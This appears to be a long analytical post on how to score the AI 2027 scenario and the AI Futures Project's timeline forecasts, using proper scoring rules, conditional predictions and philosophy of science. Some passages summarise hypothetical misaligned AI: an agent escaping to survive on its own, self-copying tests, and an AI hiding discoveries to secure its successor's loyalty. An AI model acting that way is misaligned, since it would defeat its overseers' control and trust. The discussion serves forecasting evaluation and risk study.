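Comparing the story's date, which is a mode, with a later median exaggerates how far the forecasts moved. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measured from the story's date of mid-2027, the delay appears to be three and a half years. The exaggeration is much larger for Lifland. His median moved by about three and a half years, but his new median is seven and a half years after the story's date. The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but they overstated the change.

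The group accepted some of the blame, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A journalist looking for the old forecast would naturally have used the date in the story.

At least one article included the qualification. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says that the team "named 2027" as the year of fully autonomous coding, but adds that they had described this as a "most likely" guess and that some of them had longer timelines. The headline omits the qualification. In the comments on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, an author wrote that the group had contacted each publication through its general address, and that only one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

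### Were readers entitled to the year?

Critics can reasonably answer that the AI Futures Project put the year in the title. Its most widely shared graph also suggested an earlier date than the authors expected after weighing everything. The graph came from one of the group's two timelines models, which gave Lifland a median of 2028 for the superhuman coder. His overall forecast was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong or incomplete, but this figure was in a table in an appendix.

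The story's wording is also confusing. It describes AIs going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027, and the AI Futures Project comments, "This represents roughly our median guess". It adds that this could happen up to about five times slower or faster, which suggests that the median refers to the speed of the change, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean the year. The comment already appears in an early copy that a reader called Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, while the note at the top of the website that describes 2027 as the modal year dates only from 22 November 2025.

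The authors disclosed their later medians from the beginning, in a footnote on the front page and in interviews. Alexander's launch post is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a four in five chance that reality would be slower. On that description, readers should have expected a pace of roughly 75%. On launch day, a diligent reader could have found the same story described as the most likely case, as roughly the median and as unusually fast.

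When a reader complained that the later medians were tucked away, one of the authors agreed that the group perhaps should have signalled them more strongly. But he thought this might have hurt the group's credibility with people who weren't used to so many caveats. That reason is understandable, but the group was still choosing to let some readers believe the story was a firmer prediction than it was.

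Eliezer Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo disagreed about the title *AI 2027* in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, wrote that he had seen the title as "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He hadn't objected at the time because he expected that objecting would have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

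Kokotajlo then looked up the survey in which the team had voted on titles. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like" and his second "Crunchtime 2027". In hindsight he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the actual title, and even its proposed web address included 2027. Other readers defended the title. One argued that nobody would mind it if AI had clearly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that otherwise "AI 2029" would have been no better. Another thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention.

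That last defence helps the critics, because the title attracted attention by naming a date. People are entitled to hold the authors to their published claims that 2027 was the most likely single year and that a story set in it was realistic. If the authors' medians had been in the 2040s, the title would have been misleading even with a footnote. Their medians were between 2028 and the early 2030s, so the title was defensible, but they should have printed those medians next to it.

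### Scoring a single probability

Lifland told Filan that he had put the probability of AIs having the goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Suppose it was 15%, and researchers one day establish that such AIs have different goals. Someone grading the story would record a complete miss, while someone grading the probability would take into account that Lifland had thought this outcome 85% likely.

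The Brier score measures how good a stated probability was. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A 15% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.15², or 0.0225. If the grader instead treats the story's sentence as a forecast of 100%, the score is 1, more than 40 times as high.

The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. Here *q* is 85%.

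| Stated probability | Brier score if the claim fails | Brier score if it comes true | Logarithmic score if it fails | Logarithmic score if it comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

Both rules are proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes 15% and says 15% can expect a Brier score of about 0.13. Saying 0% worsens the expected score to 0.15, saying 50% worsens it to 0.25, and saying 100% worsens it to 0.85. A scenario writer who has to choose one set of goals for the AIs is in effect saying 100%.

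The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most when something happens that a forecaster considered nearly impossible. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for comparing forecasts of unlikely disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% can matter a great deal. But it can't be used to score a story by treating every sentence as a 100% forecast, because a single miss would give the author an infinitely bad score.

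In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated from METR's report that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a less than 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. If the speed-up is real, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92 and a logarithmic score above 3.2, far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored.

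There are two reasons to be careful with that result. The 4% came from the model, and the authors adjust its output before stating their own views. The outcome is also uncertain, because METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, a grader learns more from this result than from the story. Events moved faster than the authors' probabilities implied, which made the story's dates look more accurate even though it counted against the model.

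### Scoring a spread over dates

Forecasters who spread their probability over many dates need a score that covers the whole spread. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For every moment, the grader takes the stated probability that the event has already happened and compares it with 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The grader squares the difference and adds up the results over time:

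CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the stated probability that the event happens by time *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The CRPS is the Brier score for the question "Has it happened yet?", added up continuously over time. It is measured in units of time, such as years. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one date, the CRPS is the distance between that date and the event, so a grader can apply the same rule to a story.

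A simpler version scores the forecast only at the end of each year. Suppose the milestone in the invented forecast arrives in 2029. The forecaster gave probabilities of 10%, 35% and 55% that it would arrive by the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028. The right answer in those years was no, so the penalties are 0.01, 0.1225 and 0.3025. From 2029 the right answer is yes, and the stated probabilities of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% add penalties of 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0. The total is about 0.58, whereas a story that named 2027 would score 2.

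| Year in which the milestone arrives | Score of the spread | Score of a story set in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 2027 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 2028 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 2029 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 2032 | 2.38 | 5 |

The story scores better than the spread if the milestone arrives in 2026 or 2027, and worse if it arrives in any later year. If the forecaster's own probabilities are right, the spread's score will average about 1.0 and the story's 1.8.

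Graders can start scoring before the milestone arrives. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the first three terms are fixed. The spread's penalty so far is 0.435 and the story's is 2, and neither can fall. But a forecaster who predicted 2040, or who said the milestone would never arrive, has a perfect score at that point. A running total favours whoever expected the milestone latest, so a grader should publish it only with a warning that it is incomplete.

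It is better to choose a closing date in advance, such as the end of 2032, and score only the checks up to then. The scoring rule remains proper because each check is a separate Brier score. A closing date is also necessary in practice, because Lifland's August forecast leaves a 10% chance that the Automated Coder will arrive after October 2070, which is too long to wait for a grade.

An early check can reveal little, as the August forecasts show. If the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2027, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who each gave it 10%, will lose 0.01, and Lifland, who gave it less than 10%, will lose slightly less. A check in November 2027 will separate them better. Kokotajlo gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by then, so he will lose 0.25 whatever happens. Lifland gave it between 10% and 50%, so he will do better than Kokotajlo if it hasn't arrived and worse if it has.

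### Where the probabilities run out

Graders can use these rules only where authors have stated probabilities, and most sentences in a scenario have none. The AI Futures Project published ranges for the superhuman coder and a few other milestones, but no probability that agents would take instructions through Slack or that China would nationalise its AI research. Assuming that every sentence had an 80% chance would be a mistake, because the group knowingly included some details it thought unlikely.

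Asking the authors for the missing numbers now would not solve the problem, because they may misremember what they thought. In Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment, people who had given an event a 20% chance typically remembered, in hindsight, having given it 61%. If the event happened, the Brier score is 0.64 for the original estimate and 0.15 for the remembered one, so an honest lapse of memory can remove three-quarters of the penalty. Lifland's figure of 10% or 20% is less exposed to hindsight, since nobody yet knows what goals such AIs will have. But he gave it 16 months after publication and introduced it with "I forget what we said".

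Some older figures in the authors' history are also reconstructions. Kokotajlo's median for 2018 appears as 2070, but that year he recorded only a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Lifland inferred the median and marked it with a "maybe". Many probability distributions are compatible with a 30% chance by 2040, so a grader should score the 30% and ignore the 2070.

Published figures can change too, and graders need the version that readers saw. Four days after publication, Lifland and Jurkovic edited the upper end of one of Lifland's ranges from 2050 to "after 2050". They labelled the edit, so a grader can undo it. The story's text also seems to have changed. In Manuel's early copy, the US Department of Defense "quietly begins contracting" the leading AI company in late 2026. On the website, it "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" that contracting. Anthropic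 signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, so the first version predicted the start of contracting more than a year too late, while the second could still be right about the timing.

A scenario with several authors has several sets of probabilities. At publication, the three authors' medians for superhuman coders spanned five years, so one of them was likely to end up close to the truth. If the group could choose afterwards which forecast to count, it would look better than any of its members. Scoring each person separately prevents this. A grader who needs one number for the group can average the probabilities for each date and score the average.

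The average of the authors' probabilities never gets a worse Brier score than the authors get on average. If one author gives an event 20% and another gives it 60%, their average forecast is 40%. If the event happens, the joint forecast scores 0.36, while the individual scores average 0.40. If it doesn't happen, the joint forecast scores 0.16, while the individual scores average 0.20. Averaging therefore gives the group a small advantage when its members disagree, so its score shouldn't be compared with that of a critic who worked alone.

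One event can't test a forecaster's calibration, which is whether things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, even if every probability was recorded. If something they gave a 15% chance happens, they may have been careless or unlucky. Twenty independent claims are more useful, because someone whose 80% claims come true only 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 16 or more right. But the claims in a scenario are rarely independent, and the arrival of AGI is a single event. One event can still favour one forecaster over another. If AGI arrives in 2027, that will favour someone who gave that year 25% over someone who gave it 5%, by a factor of five.

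### Matching the score to the purpose

Scoring the authors' probabilities is better than scoring the story for deciding how far to trust the AI Futures Project's next forecast, because the probabilities include the authors' doubts. A grader should use the probabilities the authors published in April 2025 and score later ones as separate forecasts. Otherwise the group could claim credit for the story's date if AGI arrives in 2027 and for its own later median dates if it doesn't.

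The story is better for finding out where a forecast is going wrong, because it describes what the world should look like in the middle of 2026, with figures for revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. With only a median of 2030 for superhuman coders, readers can't tell whether the forecast is too early or too late until much nearer that date.

Anyone judging how well the group informed the public should grade what most people saw, which was the title, the main graph and the year. The later medians in a footnote should count for little in that grade, but they should count in full when judging the authors' skill as forecasters.

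Future scenario writers could make much of the grading easier by printing a probability next to each of the dozen or so claims that matter most to them. *AI 2027* had room for these probabilities in the panel beside its text, which shows figures that change as the reader scrolls.

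## How are predictions with conditions attached graded?

A grader can't score a conditional prediction if its condition is never met, even when the author gave it a probability. Scenarios contain many such predictions. Authors state some of the conditions and build others into alternative endings, but they leave most unstated, because each chapter assumes that the earlier ones came true.

### Stated, branching and hidden conditions

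Stated conditions are the easiest to find. In the early-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote that if China stole the weights of Agent-1 (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could speed up its research by nearly 50%. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that if AI is misaligned, it could move against humans as early as 2030, and that if it is aligned, power would by default go to a small group of technology executives and US officials.

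The two endings of *AI 2027* are conditional predictions on a larger scale. In the story, a committee of company and government representatives decides in October 2027 whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against them. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. If a real committee faces this choice, a grader can score the ending that matches its decision and ignore the other. If no such vote happens, the grader can count the predicted vote as one miss but can't grade either ending as written.

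Lifland told Filan that the slowdown ending also assumes the slowdown succeeds in making AI safe. The team tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on a pause of two or three months being enough, but couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic. If a real company slows down and its AI takes over anyway, a grader who reads the ending as a forecast of what follows a slowdown would call this a miss, while one who follows Lifland's description would not score it because the condition of success wasn't met. The second reading is better supported, since the team wrote in *AI 2027* that they added this branch to show a more hopeful outcome.

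Some events, such as a deal between the United States and China, occur in both endings, so a grader can score them whichever way the vote goes.

Hidden conditions are more common and harder to handle. In the February 2027 chapter, for example, China steals Agent-2, and the US president retaliates with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. If China steals nothing, the US will have nothing to retaliate for, so counting the missing cyberattacks as a second miss would penalize the forecast twice for being wrong about the theft.

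After a miss, a grader should excuse only the later claims that depend on the missed event, since excusing all of them would leave little to grade. The chapter on late 2026 describes a 30% rise in the stock market that year and a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington. Neither depends on the previous chapter's prediction that China nationalises its AI research, so both can be graded even if that prediction fails. The grader should also report how many claims were excused, because an author with one early miss and 40 excused claims has not shown much foresight.

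### What happens when the condition fails

The standard rule on prediction markets and forecasting platforms is that if a forecast's stated condition fails, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong. On Manifold, the market then resolves as "N/A" and traders get their stakes back. Metaculus lets users ask conditional questions in pairs, one in case an event happens and one in case it doesn't, and later annuls the question whose condition was not met.

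Forecasters still do best under this rule by being honest, because a void forecast gets no score whatever number they chose.

However, this method may leave very little to score. *AI 2027* contains the four conditional claims in this table. Suppose only the third condition has been met by the end of 2027.

| If... | then... | Condition met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-1's weights | its research could go nearly 50% faster | No | Void |
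| Agent-2 escapes and wants to survive on its own | it might be able to | No | Void |
| The growth in AI's time horizon keeps speeding up | by March 2027 AIs could do software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability | Yes | Scored |
| Superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 | AI reaches superintelligence at the speed given in the takeoff forecast | No | Void |

The authors' score on these claims will be either 0% or 100%, and neither would be strong evidence of how well they forecast, because a forecaster whose claims come true only half the time would have an even chance of scoring 100%. If each condition has a 25% chance of being met, a grader needs about 80 conditional claims to expect 20 whose conditions are met.

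The only one of the four claims that isn't void is also the least informative. Its condition and its outcome are both about the same trend, so whether it comes true depends almost entirely on how much the trend speeds up. The forecast of how quickly superhuman coders would lead to superintelligence is void, though it matters far more to the story.

A grader has to leave void claims out of the average instead of giving them a perfect score of 0. If the authors had given the third claim a 70% chance and it failed, their Brier score would be 0.49. Counting the three void claims as zeros would lower the average to about 0.12, which looks like good forecasting.

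Graders have to interpret conditions as much as outcomes. The takeoff forecast is conditional on superhuman coders arriving in March 2027. Read literally, it would be void if they arrived in April, but a one-month delay is a poor reason to discard it. The AI Futures Project added in a footnote that its takeoff forecasts would also be longer if the coders arrived later. A grader could therefore count a somewhat slower takeoff after a somewhat later start as consistent with the forecast, although the footnote gives no figures.

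Researchers can test some void claims by studying what a model is able to do. They can't observe an escape that never happened, but they can check in a sealed environment whether a model can copy itself to other servers and avoid detection. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team reaches its conclusion about Agent-2 in a similar way. Researchers could test the claim about Agent-1 by measuring how much the model speeds up its owner's research, because the benefit to a thief depends on that. These tests would show whether the scenario was right about the technology, but they wouldn't make a void forecast count as a hit.

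Authors can give graders more to score by publishing three probabilities for each important branch: the chance that the condition will be met, the chance of the outcome if it is, and the chance of the outcome if it isn't. The grader can then always score the first and one of the other two. For *AI 2027*, these might have been the probability of a vote to slow down and the probability of an AI takeover after each possible decision.

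Comparing the last two probabilities would not show how much a slowdown helps. In the story, the committee votes after a whistleblower leaks evidence that the AI is dangerous. If real committees slow down mainly when the evidence is alarming, takeovers could be more common after votes to slow down than after votes to continue, even if slowing down always lowers the risk.

### Why graders shouldn't use logic's "if"

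In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Grading forecasts by this rule would give forecasters credit for predictions that were never tested. In the example above, the three claims with failed conditions would all count as true, so the authors would score 75% even if the one tested claim was wrong.

Someone who predicted the opposite outcome in all four cases would also score at least 75%, because "if A, then not B" is true too when A is false. The rule gives both forecasters credit when the condition isn't met, so it can't show which of them understood AI better.

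The rule also lets anyone build up an excellent record by choosing unlikely conditions. Suppose a condition has a 5% chance of being met, and the outcome would follow only 10% of the time. The logical "if" is false only when the condition is met and the outcome doesn't follow, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. The claim is therefore 95.5% likely to count as true, even though the forecaster is 90% likely to be wrong about what would follow.

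### Conditions added afterwards

The void rule is fair only if forecasters state their conditions before they know the result. Otherwise they can excuse nearly any miss by claiming that the conditions for the prediction were never met, which is the first defence on Tetlock's list.

The AI Futures Project added a condition to its forecasts on 16 August 2026, in its second timelines update of the year. From then on, its dates for AI milestones would assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the authors hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. The group then edited the materials to match the new definition.

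Graders should ignore the condition when grading forecasts from before August. The authors had implied that their dates already allowed for slowdowns, so they were supposed to have predicted any slowdown that makes a milestone late. Graders also need the pre-edit version of the supplementary materials.

*AI 2027* needs even less allowance for unmet conditions, because its plot includes how companies and governments behave. In September 2027, OpenBrain's leaders consider stopping work on their most advanced AI but worry that a pause would give China the lead. If the real leading companies are more cautious than OpenBrain, that counts against the story's account of how companies behave and doesn't excuse any dates it gets wrong.

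Forecasts made since August are properly conditional, but the condition is badly suited to grading because companies never go quite as fast as they could. They test models before using them, and they sometimes hold one back. If the condition is taken literally, any such precaution would void every forecast the group makes. In its November update the group assumed only that there would be no "substantial" deliberate slowdown, which is better, but someone still has to decide what counts as substantial. The condition could instead name a threshold, such as a slowdown that delays the milestone by more than three months.

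Even a large slowdown can excuse only the milestones that arrive later than predicted. If a milestone arrives early despite the slowdown, it would presumably have arrived even earlier at full speed, so the predicted date was too late.

### How big is the excuse?

Anthropic soon provided a real slowdown to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would delay the training further if necessary.

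A forecaster whose dates assume full speed could point to this delay if a milestone comes late. But the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research.

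Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. He recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of both waiting periods, assuming companies applied them throughout the takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

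| Slowdown | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
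| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A grader can use these figures to estimate how much of a forecast's error an excuse explains. If dangerous capabilities arrive a year later than forecast, the training delay accounts for less than 1% of the error. Even if the estimate is much too low and the full six weeks counts as delay, it accounts for about 12%. The grader can subtract the estimated delay from the arrival date and score the forecast as usual, instead of declaring it void.

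In August the AI Futures Project found that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The delay offered as an excuse began in November, so it can't explain any of that gap.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in comparison with the lead that one American AI company has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead and still make hardly any difference to when somebody builds a dangerous AI.

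The delay estimates come from the same model that the group uses for its forecasts, so if the model is wrong about how AI progress works, the estimates may be wrong too. For the same reason, Gould and Bostock's results aren't an independent check. The group also has a reason to favor a large estimate, which would give it a better excuse for late milestones, and a reason to favor a small one, which supports its argument that Anthropic should do more. The first motive is less worrying because the group published its figure before any milestone was late.

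It is also uncertain how much Anthropic changed its plans. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement on LessWrong. One commenter there asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose such a deception. If the company was going to do that anyway, the pause would not excuse a missed prediction. A grader would need to see the original schedule to find out.

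### Warnings that may prevent what they predict

Some forecasters hope their forecasts turn out to be wrong. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040. In the plan, the United States and China make a verified agreement to slow down. The 2040 date is a recommendation, so graders shouldn't treat it as the group's new forecast.

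If there is no superintelligence by 2030, forecasters who warned of it could claim that their warning worked, and critics could reply that the danger was never real. Both explanations fit the outcome. It helps to treat the warning as a conditional prediction, because "this will happen unless people change course" is void if they do change course. The forecasters would then get no credit for accuracy, though they might deserve a great deal for being useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a similar distinction in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, where they write that it would be "poor form" to celebrate predicting a train wreck that people could have averted.

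Anyone who claims that a predicted event was prevented needs evidence that somebody acted before it was due and that the action was large enough to make a difference. An enforced international agreement could have prevented a takeover that the story places in 2030, but a delay of two or three days could not.

The forecast should also have been on track until people acted. If AI developed much as the story described and the predicted harm failed to appear only after governments intervened, prevention is a plausible explanation. But if AI research never sped up, the forecast went wrong before there was anything to prevent. Companies or countries that ignored the warning can serve as a comparison. If they fared as well as those that heeded it, the warning was probably mistaken, unless the cautious ones protected everybody.

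The best evidence would be proof, found afterward, that the danger was real. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives an example. After the vote, researchers separate several copies of the suspect AI and ask each the same questions about its earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. The researchers eventually learn that the AI had been hiding discoveries so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. If a real company found something similar, graders would have good reason to believe that the company had narrowly avoided a disaster.

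It is harder to show that a particular warning caused people to act. Vance said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*. But when asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. His having read the scenario doesn't by itself show that it changed any policy. Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. A law that cited his testimony would be stronger evidence of influence than the testimony itself.

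Anthropic's slowdown is not clear evidence of influence either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down, the first being how rapidly AI had been advancing since about the summer. Someone could reach that conclusion by watching AI progress without having read a scenario. But if companies slow down enough to prevent a disaster, a forecast that assumed full speed is void, no matter who persuaded them.

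Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by stating separately what they expect if people act and if they don't. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what people choose to do, so it isn't like a dice roll with fixed odds. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 40% if companies race and 5% if they slow down, and considers the two equally likely, which makes the overall risk 22.5%. If companies slow down and there is no disaster, the 40% is void and the 5% gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. Someone who had published only the overall figure would score about 0.05, and readers couldn't tell how much of the 22.5% was a prediction about AI and how much was a guess about human behaviour.

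### Asking forecasters about one another

The 40% in that example can never be checked, because nobody will see what would have happened if the companies had raced. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a way to get some feedback on such questions. Organisers randomly assign forecasters with excellent records to separate teams. Each team predicts the median of the other team's answers, and scores better the closer it gets.

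The organisers might ask both teams how likely an AI takeover would have been without a slowdown. If the second team's median is 30% and the first team predicted 28%, the first team scores well. The teams get results within days instead of waiting decades for an event, or forever for one that people prevented. The organisers can also ask which policies would reduce a risk most, or which explanation for an event is most convincing.

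The method should encourage honesty because neither team can see the other's answers. If both teams are careful and trying to find the truth, each can best predict the other by working out the right answer and assuming the other will too. Karger and colleagues argue that this works only if the rules leave no easier way to win. Otherwise, teams could agree on their answers in advance, or everyone could save effort by giving the obvious number, such as 50%, and expecting the others to do the same.

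Good rules can discourage collusion and laziness, but they can't correct a mistake that both teams share. If everyone believes the risk was 30% when it was really 2%, both teams will get excellent scores. This is a serious problem for AI scenarios because people who follow the subject closely have often read the same forecasts, including *AI 2027*.

Karger and colleagues accept that the method measures agreement rather than truth. They call it a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it has been shown to work, for instance by predicting events that people can check. They note that reciprocal scores and ordinary scores are highly correlated, at least in the short run. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from questions that had answers, and nobody can run the same check on events that never happened. A good reciprocal score can show that other skilled forecasters share a forecaster's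 view of a prevented disaster, but it doesn't justify grading a void prediction as correct.

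## When does a miss refute a scenario?

Suppose 2027 ends and nobody has built a superintelligence. The sentences in *AI 2027* that place it in that year will be false, and the story's schedule will have failed. But its causal account, in which AIs that code well speed up AI research and so help produce better AIs, could still prove right in 2029. We would also learn little from the miss about the authors' skill, because their median dates were later than the story's. A critic who calls the scenario refuted needs to specify whether that means a sentence, the schedule, the causal account or the authors' skill.

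Lunt (2025) published about twenty predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* so that he could fairly claim to have been right at the end of 2027. Lifland replied that he also expected most of them to come true, because *AI 2027* was roughly his 80th percentile for speed. Lunt could therefore be right about most of his list and refute only a schedule that Lifland never thought likely.

### What does the story rule out?

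The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He also held that a theory conveys more information about the world when it rules out more possible observations. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he complained that followers of Marx had made testable predictions, seen them fail, and then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He thought this saved the theory from refutation but made it unscientific.

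*AI 2027* did well by Popper's standard of falsifiability when it came out, because it gave dates and figures that events could contradict. "The same story at 75% speed" rules out less. At that speed the takeoff ends in October 2028, so the absence of superintelligence at the end of 2027 wouldn't contradict the story, though a takeoff that still hadn't begun in 2029 would.

The causal account has no date, but it would be wrong if a company's AIs did nearly all of its research for two years and the company's progress stayed at the old rate.

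### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. They also rely on assumptions about their instruments and the rest of physics, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to everything people believe, arguing that anyone can keep believing any statement by changing enough of their other beliefs.

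A date for superintelligence depends on assumptions about computing power, algorithms, how much AI helps researchers, how many experiments they need and how companies behave. Stretching the story to 75% speed means assuming that only the overall speed was wrong. Someone could equally keep the speed and conclude that research depends more on experiments than the scenario assumed, which would change the later chapters in a different way.

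The AI Futures Project ran into this problem in November 2026, when METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic far more than the project's model had predicted. Lifland and colleagues knew the model was wrong and looked for the mistake in its parameters and structure, but they could not reach strong conclusions about which part to change.

The observation may also be flawed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration may come from extra computing power for experiments. METR had concluded that faster growth in computing power for training was not a big part of the explanation, but it did not rule out computing power for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model in which doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no additional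 help. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### Does the repair predict anything new?

Scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction, and sometimes they are right to. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory, they kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They worked out where that planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found one.

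In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for repairs made to a theory after a failed prediction. A good repair explains the failure and also makes new predictions, at least some of which come true. He called a series of such repairs "progressive". He called the series "degenerating" if the repairs only explain events that have already happened.

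The AI Futures Project arrived at 75% by fitting the story to events up to August 2026, so it gets no credit for matching them. The figure has to be tested on later events. If events were moving at 75% of the story's speed, then by November 2026, 19 months after publication, they should have reached its 14th month, June 2026. But Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that the acceleration due to AI was then at the level the story depicted for April 2027, five months ahead of schedule. On this measure, events had covered 24 months of the story in 19, a pace of 126%.

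The repair therefore made a new prediction, and it failed within three months on the quantity that matters most to the plot. The group could reply that it had already warned about applying a pace to AI's help with research. But the story's takeoff depends on that help, so a multiplier that doesn't apply to it is a poor way to date the takeoff.

The same result supports the causal account, which says that AI research will speed up as AI gets better at it. The support is provisional, because METR's estimate is very uncertain and the stretched story might fit its lower end. But it would have been premature to reject the causal account in February, when AI's help with research had the lowest score of any category.

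### How much should a miss cost?

Forecasters rarely rule out an outcome. They give it a probability, so a miss can't strictly refute them, but it can make their view less credible than a rival's. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave it.

Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and a rival gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the first forecaster had given that outcome 90% and the rival 99%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so the first forecaster loses very little credibility relative to the rival. A forecaster who had given 2027 a 40% chance would lose more, with a ratio of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. The third column of the table shows how much someone who had trusted both equally should now trust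 the forecaster over the rival.

| Chance the forecaster gave 2027 | Ratio to the 1% rival if it doesn't arrive | Trust in the forecaster, starting from 50% | Ratio to the 1% rival if it does arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 48% | 10 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 38% | 40 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9% | 90 |

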